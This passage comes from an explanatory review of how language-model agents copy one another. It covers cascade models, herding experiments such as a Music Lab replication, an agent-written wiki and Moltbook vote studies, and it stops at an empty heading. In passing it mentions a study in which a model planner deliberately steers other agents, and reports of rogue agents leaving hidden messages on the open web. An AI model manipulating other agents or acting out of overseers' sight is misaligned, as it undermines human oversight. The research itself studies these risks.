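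He and colleagues added one sentence to the instructions, telling agents to choose their first cell at random. This raised the average payoff over the whole game by 9.4 points. Agents given the new instruction also copied more than the default agents, and their copying was more closely associated with success. They probably benefited from having different discoveries to copy.

Every player had three neighbours, but the average number of steps between any two players ranged from 2.2 to 3.9 across the networks, so news of a good cell travelled faster in some than in others. Earlier computer simulations had suggested that slow networks do better on difficult problems because they preserve variety. Mason and Watts found that people did better in the faster networks, and suggested that people copy loosely enough to keep some variety anyway.

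The language-model agents with random starts also earned about 2.3 points more in the fastest networks than in the slowest. The default agents showed no clear effect. He and colleagues found no sign that slow networks helped on the harder landscapes. This is modest evidence that faster sharing of true scores helps agents. The full benefit of sharing is unknown because no language-model agents played without neighbours.

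Sharing reduced variety among the agents. The average distance between agents with random starts fell from about 52 cells, the distance expected by chance, to two or three by the last round. In the human groups, it fell from 43 to 10. The differences between networks had also vanished by then, since agents so close together have little left to learn from one another.

### When copying helped

Copying can only help if somebody has a better answer, and it works best if several peers have it. In a further experiment, Hao and colleagues gave GPT-4o agents four peers and controlled how many of them were right:

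| Right peers out of four | Agent's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

Having one right peer made little difference, but having two made a large one. Agents that need help seldom have two. In the main experiment, 49% of the agents that were wrong and kept their answer on reconsidering had no right peer, and only 11% faced a majority that was right. Hao and colleagues found that copying did more good than harm when at least one peer was right. After adjusting for how many peers supported the agent's first answer, they estimate that agents corrected 33% of their errors and lost 24% of their right answers. By the break-even rule, those rates improve accuracy for any agent that starts below about 58% accuracy.

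Agents also gain more when they start searching in different places, as the random starts show. They gain too when the result they copy comes with an accurate measure of how good it is, provided they use that measure to decide whom to follow.

An agent that sees a peer's exact score can tell whether the peer's solution is better than its own, but not whether it is the best available. The hardest landscapes in He and colleagues' game have eight lower peaks, with payoffs of roughly 70 to 85. It is sensible for an agent to leave a cell worth 50 for a neighbour's cell worth 80, but if all 16 agents do the same, nobody may be left to find the cell worth 100. Even with random starts and accurate payoffs, groups of language-model agents failed to find a payoff of 99 or more in about a quarter to two fifths of their games.

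## Can a few early choices decide what a population settles on?

In the search game, agents saw accurate payoffs along with their neighbours' choices. If agents instead choose one after another and see only what earlier agents chose, the first two or three can determine what all the rest choose, even when every agent reasons correctly.

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives an example in which 100 people choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants. Everyone knows that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being better. Each person also has a private hint, which may be wrong, and all the hints are equally reliable. Suppose 99 hints favour B, but the person whose hint favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person works out what the first one's hint must have been. It cancels out her own, so she relies on the 51% and goes to A too. She would have made the same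 choice whatever her hint, so the third person learns nothing from it and reasons just as she did. All 100 end up at A, although their hints taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

### Two matching choices are enough

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) calculated how often this goes wrong when the hints arrive at random. In their terms, a cascade starts when an agent's best choice no longer depends on its own information.

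Take two options that are equally likely to be the better one, and give each agent a private signal that is right 70% of the time. One signal for A multiplies the odds in A's favour by 0.7 ÷ 0.3 = 2.33. The first two agents choose A, each on the strength of its own signal. The third agent's signal points to B. It now has two signals for A and one for B:

odds that A is better = 2.33² ÷ 2.33 = 2.33, a probability of 70%

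So the third agent should choose A against its own signal. It would also have chosen A if its signal had favored A, so its choice reveals nothing about that signal. The fourth agent and every agent after it still have only two informative choices to go on.

Assume that an agent that finds the evidence balanced follows its own signal. The first two agents are then both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09. In the remaining 42% of cases they disagree, their signals cancel, and the third agent starts afresh. The chance that the eventual cascade is wrong is therefore

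0.09 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.09 ÷ 0.58, or about 16%

Adding agents doesn't lower this figure, because a cascade has started within the first ten agents 99% of the time, and additional followers after that add no evidence. The figure does depend a lot on what agents do when their evidence is balanced. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' example, they toss a coin, so the second agent may agree with the first by chance, and the probability of a wrong cascade rises to about 25%.

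If 11 agents with the same signals vote without seeing one another's choices, the majority is wrong only about 8% of the time. With 101 agents, it is wrong far less than once in 1,000 votes.

An individual agent still does better by following, since it errs 16% of the time when it joins a cascade and 30% of the time when it relies on its own signal. But its following harms the agents that choose after it. If Banerjee's second diner had followed her own hint to B, the third would have known of two hints for B, counting her own, and one for A, and would have gone to B. Banerjee calls this harm a herd externality. He shows that people who don't yet know their place in the queue may all prefer a rule that stops the first few from seeing anyone else's choice.

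### Cascades break easily

A long cascade contains no more evidence than a short one, so a little new information can end it. If a public signal for B arrives that is as reliable as any agent's own, an agent with a private signal for B has two signals on each side and follows its private one. The agents therefore start learning from one another again.

Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how public signals affect the chance of a correct cascade when signals are right 75% of the time. Without any public signals, the 1,000th agent is in a correct cascade with probability 0.81. This probability rises to 0.86 if an average of one public signal arrives per 1,000 agents, and to 0.98 if ten do.

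It also helps if agents can see their predecessors' signals as well as their choices. A follower's signal would then still add to the shared evidence, and a long enough run of contrary signals would reverse the population's choice. An agent that reads a peer's full report is closer to this situation than one that reads only a count of choices, provided the report includes the evidence against the peer's conclusion.

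Someone who controls the quality of the agents' information can start a cascade on purpose. In *Steering the Herd*, Arghal, He and colleagues (2025) add to the model a planner who sets how reliable each agent's signal is but doesn't falsify it. After one agent with a 70% signal has chosen A, the probability that A is better is 70%. If the planner lowers every later agent's signal to 60% reliability, and the agents know this, a signal for B can't outweigh the first choice, so every agent from the second on chooses A. Arghal and colleagues also ran simulations in which language models played both the planner and the agents. The planner's strategy broadly followed the theory, with some departures that they attribute to reasoning that doesn't follow the rules of probability. These simulations test deliberate steering and don't measure how often agents go wrong without it.

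### Do people and models follow the theory?

*Learning Through Imitation* (2026) cites a 2010 meta-study by Weizsäcker, which found that subjects in social learning experiments follow their private information more often than is best for them. But this also lets their private information reach people who choose later.

For language models, the answer seems to depend on how reliable the signals are. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) gave nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a legal, medical or investment case to decide, along with a private signal and the choices of one to three advisers. In the table, a weight of 1 means the model used the information exactly as probability theory requires.

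| Case | Reliability of each signal | Weight on own signal | Weight on advisers' choices | Followed own signal when evidence balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 40% |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 54% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 61% |

In the legal case, the models treated an adviser who was right 55% of the time as if he were right about 58% of the time, and their own signal as if it were right 54% of the time. That error is small for one decision, but it is enough to make the second agent in a queue follow the first against its own signal, and the cascade then depends on one weak signal. In the investment case, models followed their own signal in 61% of the balanced trials. If agents in the 70% example did the same, about 23% of cascades would be wrong.

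Each level of reliability was paired with a different story, so something about the legal case, rather than the level of reliability, may have caused the difference. The design also tests only single decisions, with the advisers' choices written in advance.

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, found even less herding. They used language models to repeat classic studies of herd behaviour in investment. The models relied mainly on their private information, more so than people had. Instructions could still guide the models to herd when herding was the best choice.

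### The Music Lab

The Music Lab, a classic experiment from 2006, can show how a population builds up its own record of choices, which advisers' choices written in advance can't. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts set up a website with 48 songs by unknown bands, where participants could listen to songs, rate them and download the ones they liked.

Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. Each time, they assigned some participants to an independent world without download counts and the rest to eight influence worlds that displayed the counts. Each world kept its own counts, starting from zero. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, and in the second, the influence worlds listed them by number of downloads.

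The worlds had the same songs, so differences between them had to come from chance and from what earlier participants had done. When participants could see the counts, the songs' success was more unequal and harder to predict, especially when the most popular songs were listed first.

### The same experiment with 168,480 agents

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Farnoosh Hashemi and colleagues adapted this design to populations of language-model agents. They used an AI music generator to create 48 new songs, so that no model could know from training how popular a song was. The agents got only titles and lyrics. Each agent had a persona with an age, gender, country and two favourite music genres. It chose four songs from the list of titles, read their lyrics, and decided whether to recommend each one.

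For each of 13 models, Hashemi and colleagues created 17 worlds:

- One independent world had 1,440 agents that saw no counts.
- Eight weak-influence worlds had 720 agents each. These saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song, but the titles appeared in a new random order for every agent.
- Eight strong-influence worlds, also with 720 agents each, listed the most recommended songs first and told the agents so.

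The agents acted in turn, and every recommendation raised the count that the next agent saw. The count could affect an agent twice, first when it picked which titles to open and again when it judged the lyrics. The first step may matter more, because an agent can't recommend a song it hasn't opened.

Hashemi and colleagues define a song's intrinsic appeal as its share of recommendations in the independent world. This share reflects the taste of one model with these personas, so a population that moves away from that taste hasn't necessarily picked worse songs.

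### Divergence and unpredictability

Two measures carry most of the results. The first is Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. If *p*ᵢ is song *i*'s share of recommendations in an influence world and *q*ᵢ its share in the independent world, then

divergence = sum over all songs of *p*ᵢ × log(*p*ᵢ ÷ *q*ᵢ)

The divergence is zero when every song has the same share of recommendations in both worlds, and it grows faster than the shares move. Suppose there are only two songs, each with half of the recommendations in the independent world. If influence moves the shares to 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.02. If it moves them to 80% and 20%, a shift three times as large, the divergence is 0.19, nearly ten times as much. Hashemi and colleagues add half a recommendation to every count so that no share is zero.

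The second measure, unpredictability, compares the influence worlds with one another. For each song, take the difference between its shares in two worlds, ignoring the sign, and average over all 28 pairs of the eight worlds. Then average over the 48 songs:

unpredictability = average over songs and pairs of worlds of |share in one world − share in the other|

The two measures can come apart. If every world crowned the same unexpected winner, divergence would be high and unpredictability low.

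### What the counts did

Every model's recommendations diverged from its independent choices under both weak and strong influence. Mean divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. As the two-song example suggests, nine times the divergence probably means that the shares moved about three times as far as they did for humans.

The eight other models diverged 2.4 times as far as the five reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer, under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. When songs were listed by popularity, GPT-5 diverged about as far as people did, while Gemma 3 4B, the least capable model in the set, diverged more than eight times as far.

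Unpredictability under strong influence averaged 0.024 across the models, compared with 0.003 between two random halves of the independent world. With 48 songs, the average share is 0.021, so a song's share typically differed between two worlds by more than the average share. Making one world match another would require reassigning about 57% of its recommendations, compared with 7% for the two halves of the independent world. All 13 models were less predictable than people under weak influence, but under strong influence Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable.

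Hashemi and colleagues stress that the comparison with people is loose. People heard music by real bands, chose how many songs to sample, and downloaded songs instead of recommending them. They also favoured the top of the list even when its order was random, which most models hardly did, so part of the human response to a popularity-ordered list was due to position. The models also differed from people before they saw any counts. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs do equally well, averaged 0.446 in the models' independent worlds and was 0.187 in the human one. Agents that share a model tend to choose the same songs even without seeing counts, much as Opus agents all chose the variance ratio.

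### The first 30 agents

Hashemi and colleagues tested how much the early choices mattered by correlating the recommendations of the first 30 of the 720 agents in each influence world with those of all later agents. They compared this with the correlation between the whole influence world and the independent one. Thirty agents can make at most 120 recommendations, so if agents did not influence each other, the first 30 should predict a song's popularity less well than 1,440 independent agents do.

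| Population | Weak influence: independent choices | Weak influence: first 30 | Strong influence: independent choices | Strong influence: first 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.740 | 0.316 | 0.557 | 0.723 |
| GPT-5 | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.741 | 0.947 | 0.779 | 0.858 |
| GPT-4o | 0.666 | 0.765 | 0.673 | 0.792 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.305 | 0.792 | 0.118 | 0.998 |
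| Mean of reasoning models | 0.738 | 0.878 | 0.689 | 0.882 |
| Mean of other models | 0.487 | 0.866 | 0.336 | 0.932 |

The first 30 agents were the better predictor in all 13 models under strong influence, and in all but GPT-5 under weak influence. Among people, the first 30 were the better predictor only when the list put popular songs first.

With Gemma 3 4B, the ranking after 30 agents was almost identical to the final ranking and had little to do with the model's preferences when it chose alone. Sonnet 4.6 populations stayed fairly close to the model's independent preferences, but the early agents' choices still predicted the final ranking better than those preferences did.

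These correlations don't isolate the very first choices, because the second agent already saw the first one's recommendations, and all 30 agents had influenced one another by the time they finished.

### Did the populations correct themselves?

A cascade in the 1992 models never ends without outside news. In the Music Lab it could, because a participant who listened to an unpopular song might like it and add to its count. Hashemi and colleagues applied a method that the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt had used on the human data. They split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half, then checked which half agreed more closely with the independent ranking.

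People moved back towards the independent ranking in 15 of 16 worlds. The average rank correlation between popularity and appeal rose from 0.633 to 0.773 under weak influence and from 0.575 to 0.660 under strong influence. Among the models, some worlds moved towards the independent ranking and others away from it, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero.

A change near zero is less alarming for a population that never strayed far, such as GPT-5's, than for one that did, such as Gemma 3 4B's. Hashemi and colleagues also grant that correction might come in a longer run. But their agents read the lyrics before recommending anything, so they had the same means of correction as people did. The models may have corrected less because they lacked people's habit of trusting their own judgement too much, though the experiment doesn't test this.

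### Changing the settings

The agents may have strayed so far from their own taste because they could open only four songs. When Hashemi and colleagues repeated the strong-influence and independent worlds with 12 songs per agent, divergence fell in all 13 models, from an average of 1.19 to 0.75. Unpredictability fell less, from 0.024 to 0.020. Opening more songs therefore kept populations closer to their own taste, but different worlds still ended up with different winners.

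Hashemi and colleagues lowered the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 1.0 to 0.7 for the eight models without reasoning. Mean divergence rose slightly, from 1.62 to 1.75, so the variety between worlds doesn't depend on especially random output.

The form of the signal stayed the same throughout, an exact number beside each title. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-examined an earlier herding experiment in which a model read how many peers had chosen each answer. When agents instead had to infer their peers' opinions from a round-table discussion, herding fell considerably and in some set-ups disappeared. The Hashemi experiment avoids one fault of the earlier herding experiment, because its counts came from real agents' choices, but its results may hold mainly for systems that display a running tally. Many systems do display one, such as a download counter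 or a leaderboard.

### Do more capable models herd less?

In this experiment, a few early choices did decide what a population settled on. Hashemi and colleagues compared each model's results with its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Scores ranged from 1 for Gemma 3 4B to 48 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models with higher scores tended to show less divergence, with a rank correlation of −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the weak-influence result fell just short of statistical significance. Unpredictability relative to each model's own baseline also tended to be lower for higher-scoring models, with correlations of −0.73 under strong influence and −0.72 under weak influence.

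Thirteen models is a small sample, and the reasoning models were also more capable, averaging 32 on the index while the others averaged 11. It is therefore unclear from the correlation whether capability or reasoning protects a population. Lower susceptibility also didn't guarantee that a population corrected itself. Hashemi and colleagues expect better models to resist counts on simple tasks like this one, but they warn that harder tasks, persuasion and rewards for agreement could make models more susceptible.

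*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about size. In its study, agents assessed applications in sequence, each seeing the positions of those before it. Models with 70 billion parameters or more agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected under 0.1% of errors, which the paper attributes to later agents repeating the first agent's decision. Later agents also denied 23% more applications when an earlier agent used a hedged phrase such as "slightly elevated but acceptable" than when it described the same data neutrally.

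Size is different from capability, and the tasks also differ. Near-total agreement is also weak evidence of a cascade without a comparison group that chooses independently, like the one in the song experiment, because copies of one model often agree anyway.

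## Do agents copy one another outside the laboratory?

In the experiments so far, researchers chose what each agent could see. Outside the laboratory, agents find their own material, and usually nobody records what they read. A rare exception is a small public wiki where agents that OpenAI was testing on timed questions left notes for one another in May and June 2026. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) analysed the complete record of their edits.

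The record is useful because the researchers could reconstruct what an agent could see just before each edit. The wiki had no index, so an agent could look only at the page it was editing and at a feed of the latest edits, newest first. Agents carried no memory from one run to the next, and a typical username stayed active for about two hours, so later agents could learn from earlier ones only through the text.

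De Marzo and colleagues studied the 1,201 usernames used at least once to write on a page about a test question. Each new arrival had to choose a page, a name and a way of wording its notes.

### Choosing a page

Of the 1,201 newcomers, 403 began by creating a new page and 798 by adding to an existing one. When agents added to a page they had not edited before, 89% of the time they chose one that appeared in the last 100 edits. They were more likely to choose pages with a larger share of those edits. The slope was 0.87, so a page with a share 10 percentage points larger was about 8.7 points more likely to be chosen.

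A page with many recent edits usually has many past authors too, so De Marzo and colleagues held each number constant in turn. Among pages with 3 to 11 past authors, a page with ten edits in the feed was about eight times as likely to attract a newcomer as a page with one. Among pages with 3 to 8 edits in the feed, the chance of attracting a newcomer rose by a factor of 2.3 once a page had a few past authors, then stayed flat up to about 50 authors. A page's past success mattered little once its edits had dropped out of the feed, whereas in the song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, every recommendation stayed in the count permanently.

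De Marzo and colleagues simulated this habit to see whether it could explain why agents gathered on a few pages. Their simulated agents arrive one at a time and make as many edits, on as many pages, as the real ones did. Whenever an agent needs another page, it creates one with probability 0.26, the rate in the real data. Otherwise, it picks one of the last 100 edits at random and goes to the page where that edit was made. Its edit then puts the page back at the top of the feed, which makes the next agent more likely to pick it.

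| Agents that met on a page | Share of real pages | Share of simulated pages |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 | 21% | 19% |
| At least 10 | 9.7% | 8.4% |
| At least 20 | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| At least 40 | 0.7% | 0.5% |

The fit is close, but something other than copying could also produce it. Agents with the same task tended to run at about the same time, and each had a good reason to write on a page about its own task. Suppose a fifth of the agents running have questions about OECD statistics and all write on one OECD page. That page will fill about a fifth of the feed, and the next agent will have about a one-in-five chance of choosing it, even if it never looks at the feed.

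De Marzo and colleagues conclude that agents picked from the lines they could see without evaluating the pages. Their analysis doesn't separate agents by task, so it can't rule out the simpler explanation that agents chose pages on the subject of their own task. Copying may still have determined which of those pages an agent chose, since the wiki had 679 task pages for 41 groups of tasks.

### Choosing a name

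The agents had to choose usernames for the wiki, and the test included no instructions on what to choose. They built names from capitalised pieces, as in "OpenAIResearchHelperMay08". The 1,201 usernames contain 4,128 of these pieces, of which only 256 are distinct. De Marzo and colleagues tracked eight recurring elements, including "Scout" and "Helper", and found that newcomers used each element at about the same rate as it appeared in the previous 30 usernames.

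That match alone would not demonstrate copying, since agents that share a model may favour the same pieces anyway.

The timing is better evidence. De Marzo and colleagues estimated the influence of the last 30 names and the 30 before them together:

chance of using a piece ≈ constant + 0.83 × (share in last 30 names) + 0.19 × (share in the 30 before)

If a piece of a name becomes 10 percentage points more common among the last 30 names, and its share of the 30 before them stays the same, a newcomer's chance of using it rises by about 8.3 points. If agents were following a fixed habit, the two sets would predict the newcomer's choice roughly equally well, because each would be an equally good sample of that habit. The popular pieces also changed within days, from "Watcher" on 17 June to "Scout" and "OECD" on 20 June.

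However, something else about the runs could have changed at the same time. "OECD" refers to a source of test questions, so it probably became popular partly because more agents had OECD tasks. A generic piece such as "Scout" is harder to explain that way.

An agent's name also depended on the page where it first wrote. De Marzo and colleagues found a weight of 0.64 for the names of the page's earlier authors and 0.37 for the last 30 names in the feed. The weights were closer, at 0.53 and 0.45, when they included all 3,099 usernames, many of which belonged to agents that only posted links.

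De Marzo and colleagues' model of naming gives each newcomer a name made of three pieces. It copies each piece from one of the last 30 names with probability 0.93 and invents it with probability 0.07. The simulated population ends up with 252 different pieces, compared with 256 in reality, and uses the most popular one 477 times, compared with 432. De Marzo's team chose the 7% rate to match those two figures, so that agreement is expected. The same rate also reproduces how many pieces were rare, fairly common or very common, which is more impressive. Researchers have used the same kind of model to explain the turnover of baby names.

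### Choosing how to word a note

To study wording, De Marzo and colleagues chose 17 conventions, each with two interchangeable forms. Two were names coined on the wiki, seven were pairs of near-synonyms, and eight were typographic habits. The researchers checked whether an agent's first use of a convention followed the forms already on the page.

| Type of convention | Example | Slope | Average sum of the two floors |
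|---|---|---|---|
| Coined names | "R4" or "#4" for the fourth question | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| Near-synonyms | "deadline" or "horizon" | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| Typographic habits | "CONFIRMED" or "confirmed" | 0.86 | 0.28 |

A slope of 1 would mean that agents copied each form exactly in proportion to its share on the page. All three types came fairly close. The "floors" in the last column measure how often agents wrote a form that the page didn't contain. They come from this rule for the chance that an agent writes form A:

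P(A) = μA + (1 − μA − μB) × ρ

- ρ is the share of form A among the earlier uses on the page. If the page contains neither form, ρ is the share among the last 30 uses anywhere on the wiki.
- μA is the floor for A, the chance that an agent writes A when it sees only B.
- μB is the floor for B, the chance that an agent writes B when it sees only A.
- 1 − μA − μB is what remains after the floors, and it determines how strongly the agent responds to what it sees.

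Agents that saw only "confirmed" on the page still wrote "CONFIRMED" 14% of the time, so μA is 0.14 for the capitalised form. Assume that μB is also 0.14, which makes the sum equal to the average of 0.28 for typographic habits. If three quarters of the uses on a page are in capitals, then

P(capitals) = 0.14 + 0.72 × 0.75 = 0.68

The same agent would write capitals 14% of the time on a page with no capitals and 86% of the time on a page with only capitals. For "R4", μA is about 0.05. If μB is set to 0.04 to match the average for coined names, an agent would write "R4" 73% of the time on a page where it made up three quarters of the uses.

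De Marzo and colleagues interpret the floors as the model's own habits. A model has a usual way of writing numbers or using capitals, and it sometimes reverts to that style regardless of how the page is written. An agent is much less likely to produce a term that other agents invented without having read it. This interpretation is plausible, but nobody ran these agents on an empty wiki to get a baseline, so some of what looks like habit may come from text the agents read elsewhere.

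In both examples, the agent picks the majority form slightly less often than the 75% that random copying would give, so by the biologists' test the agents copied without being conformist. They could still have a mild preference for the majority if the researchers sometimes misjudged what an agent had read, because such errors would flatten the slope and hide the preference.

Agents followed the page more often than the rest of the wiki. In 348 first uses, the majority form on the page differed from the majority form among the last 30 uses across the wiki, and agents chose the page's form 72% of the time. Conventions therefore became consistent within pages but differed between them. Two uses of a convention were on average 19 percentage points more likely to match if they came from the same page.

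De Marzo and colleagues' simulation, which combines the page model with the wording rule, gives a gap of 15 points. Across the 17 conventions, its predictions of how often two uses match correlate at 0.81 with the real rates, and are off by about 7 points within pages and 6 between pages. According to the abstract, each of the three models has a single free parameter, but this one has two fitted floors for each convention, or 34 numbers in all. Its fit is therefore less remarkable than that of the page model, whose one parameter came directly from the data.

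### Limits of the wiki record

The wiki study is observational, so it can't establish that the text on a page caused an agent's choice. The researchers know only what an agent could have read. Usernames also don't reliably identify agents, since a run could rename itself and different runs sometimes used the same generic name. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes messages that agents left on other sites, which some of the wiki's visitors may have read. METR (2026) investigated another case, in which agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files to a shared message board.

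Researchers could settle the question of cause fairly easily by giving the same agent two copies of a page, identical except that one uses "R4" and the other "#4", and seeing which form it writes with each.

Most choices in the wiki study were also between equally good options. "R4" is no better than "#4", but copying whichever is already there makes a note easier for the next agent to understand, so an agent with excellent judgement would copy it too. Agents could copy every abbreviation on a page and still reject a bad method, even though De Marzo and colleagues argue that a population that copies options in proportion to their popularity has no opinion of its own. The notes also contained answers to test questions, but the study doesn't measure whether agents copied wrong answers as readily as right ones.

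### Do votes change what agents post?

Unlike the wiki, social platforms built for agents have ratings. The best known is Moltbook, which launched in January 2026 and works like the discussion site Reddit. Agents write posts in topic-based communities, comment on other posts and vote them up or down, and the feed can rank posts by score. If agents learn from approval, their later posts should resemble their earlier posts that scored well.

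Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested this by turning each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar posts lie close together. They divided each agent's posts into consecutive blocks of, for example, ten. Within each block, they picked out the 30% of posts with the highest scores and the 30% with the lowest, and then measured how the next block compared with both:

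net progress = (change in distance from low-scoring posts) − (change in distance from high-scoring posts)

If an agent's next block is 0.05 closer to its high-scoring posts and 0.04 further from its low-scoring ones, its net progress is 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09. An agent's subjects can drift for many reasons, so Li and colleagues repeated the calculation after shuffling the scores among the posts in each block. Real and shuffled scores gave almost the same results, both centred on zero. Votes did not noticeably change what the agents wrote about, and a similar test of word patterns showed no effect on style.

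Commenting had no visible effect on what an agent wrote later either. Li and colleagues compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. Relative to other posts from the same day, the later posts were no closer to the post it had commented on than the earlier ones were.

Agents may have had few votes to learn from, though. *Form Without Function* (2026) counted no upvotes on 53.9% of Moltbook posts. In many blocks, the high-scoring and low-scoring posts must have been tied or differed by only a vote or two. An agent would also have to look up its old scores before they could influence it, and the data don't show whether it did.

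These results are consistent with the wiki study. On the wiki, an agent matched the page it was editing, whereas Li and colleagues looked for changes that lasted over an agent's next ten or twenty posts. An agent can match a page without changing how it posts afterwards, because its model's weights are fixed.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, reach the opposite conclusion about votes. For each agent, they calculated the share of its posts that came after its most upvoted one. This share was about 60% among agents with the most karma (Moltbook's running total of approval) and about 35% among those in the middle of the karma ranking. They take this as a sign that votes encourage agents, especially popular ones, to post more.

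Chance explains part of the pattern. If an agent's top post is equally likely to be any of its posts, an agent with three posts will on average have written one of them (33%) after the top post, and an agent with seven, the platform's average, will have written three (43%). Agents with little karma probably have fewer posts, so the share written after their top post should be lower even if votes have no effect.

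The 60% is higher than expected by chance, but it could have other causes. An agent that keeps posting collects more karma, so the posting may cause the popularity. Moltbook was also busiest just after its launch, when posts had a larger audience. An agent that joined then would tend to have its greatest success before it had written most of its posts.

Feng and colleagues also compared each agent's posts with the persona it declares in its profile. Of 9,214 agents, 71% wrote posts less similar to their persona after their most upvoted post than before it, and the average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. But agents drifted from their personas whether or not they had received many votes. In a separate analysis of posts and comments, average similarity fell from 0.509 on an agent's first day to 0.476 by its seventh.

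A wave of near-identical posts may have added to the drift. On 9 February, agents published 356,389 posts for a token-trading scheme, 96% of that day's total. An agent that began publishing these posts after its most upvoted post would appear to have abandoned its persona because of the votes. Li and colleagues' test is more convincing because it compares each agent's high-scoring posts with its low-scoring ones and checks the result against shuffled votes.

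### Popularity without a controlled test

According to *Let There Be Claws* (2026), which covers a 12-day period after Moltbook's launch, the Gini coefficient was 0.601 for posts and 0.992 for upvotes, so a small number of agents received nearly all the upvotes. Early accounts gained a disproportionate share of attention. Agents may have favoured posts that were already popular, but early accounts also had more time to collect upvotes. The platform's feed could also have contributed to the concentration by putting popular posts where agents were most likely to see them.

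De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, followed Moltbook for eight months and collected more than 4 million posts. They compared each post's upvotes with the size of its discussion:

average upvotes ∝ (number of comments)^0.79

A post with ten times as many comments therefore has about 6.2 times as many upvotes. On Reddit, where the exponent is about 1, it would have about ten times as many. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for downvotes, the post's age and its author's popularity. Upvotes rise less steeply with comments among agents than among people, but this doesn't show whether seeing a high score makes an agent vote, comment or change what it writes.

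To find out whether agents copy one another outside the laboratory, researchers would have to assign scores at random. *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026) did this in a laboratory, where a random head start in visible popularity raised a paper's selection rate among GPT-5.6 Sol agents from 14% to 60%. None of the Moltbook studies described here assigned scores at random.

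### How far did people direct the agents?

People also produced some of the behaviour on Moltbook that appeared to come from agents. They wrote the agents' initial instructions and could tell them what to post. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered accounts, an average of 88 each. Only about 185,000 accounts posted or commented during De Marzo and colleagues' study. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) cautions that researchers cannot tell whether a given account acts on its own, follows a person's directions or has a person typing its posts.

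Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to estimate the human share from the timing of posts. The software behind most agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, while a person can prompt an agent at any moment. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = (standard deviation of the gaps between posts) ÷ (average gap)

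Gaps between posts of 3, 4 and 5 hours average 4 hours and have a coefficient of variation of about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours have the same average but a coefficient of about 1.1. Li classified agents below 0.5 as probably autonomous and agents above 1 as probably under human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were in the autonomous group, 54.8% were in the human-influenced group, and the rest were in between. None of the six viral episodes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

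These percentages are rough. An agent might post irregularly because it found nothing worth posting about on some visits, and a person could write the instructions for an agent that posts at regular intervals. Li found no relation between an agent's timing and signs of human involvement in its posts or its owner's profile.

After a 44-hour shutdown, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This suggests that agents with irregular timing had more attentive owners, but it doesn't show that the owners dictated the agents' posts.

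Coordinated accounts can also make a habit appear to be spreading. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes an invitation on Moltbook that asked agents to repeat it in their own posts. Seven accounts with synchronised timing posted most of the copies. Some other agents joined in, but they stopped when the seven did.

Owners' instructions to their agents could bias the tests of votes in either direction. An owner seeking attention may tell an agent to write more of whatever scored well, while one selling something may have it post the same advertisement regardless of votes. Repeating the shuffled-vote test on only the most regular agents would reduce this problem but leave far fewer agents to study.

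## How easily does agreement change when the examples change?

Nobody controlled which examples the agents saw on the wiki or on Moltbook. Gao and Xiao controlled the examples in their experiment, but they gave all 150 agents the same five reports as exemplars and never replaced them. The agents moved towards those reports, but the experiment doesn't show what the same agents would have done with a different five.

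Gao and Xiao's results hint that agreement among agents depends on the examples they see. On the price impact question, four of the five exemplars used the same kind of measure, and nearly all the agents using the Amihud ratio gave it up. The exemplars were split on the volume question, and the agents stayed divided. Gao and Xiao conclude that agents imitate whichever top report they attend to most. If so, five different reports could have led the agents to agree on something else.

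The hint is weak because the two questions differ in more than their exemplars. Most agents had measured price moves around individual trades before they saw any exemplar, so they may already have favored that method. A test would need to show agents four Amihud reports and one of the other kind.

In the first round, the Amihud ratio had shown a much smaller fall in price impact than measures based on individual trades. If four of the exemplars had used the Amihud ratio and the agents had followed them just as willingly, the population would presumably have agreed on something close to that smaller figure. Since 40% of first-round reports used the Amihud ratio, five reports drawn at random would include at least three that used it about 32% of the time. Gao and Xiao's reviewers seem to have favoured the more common measure, which lowers those odds.

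### Replacing every example on a page

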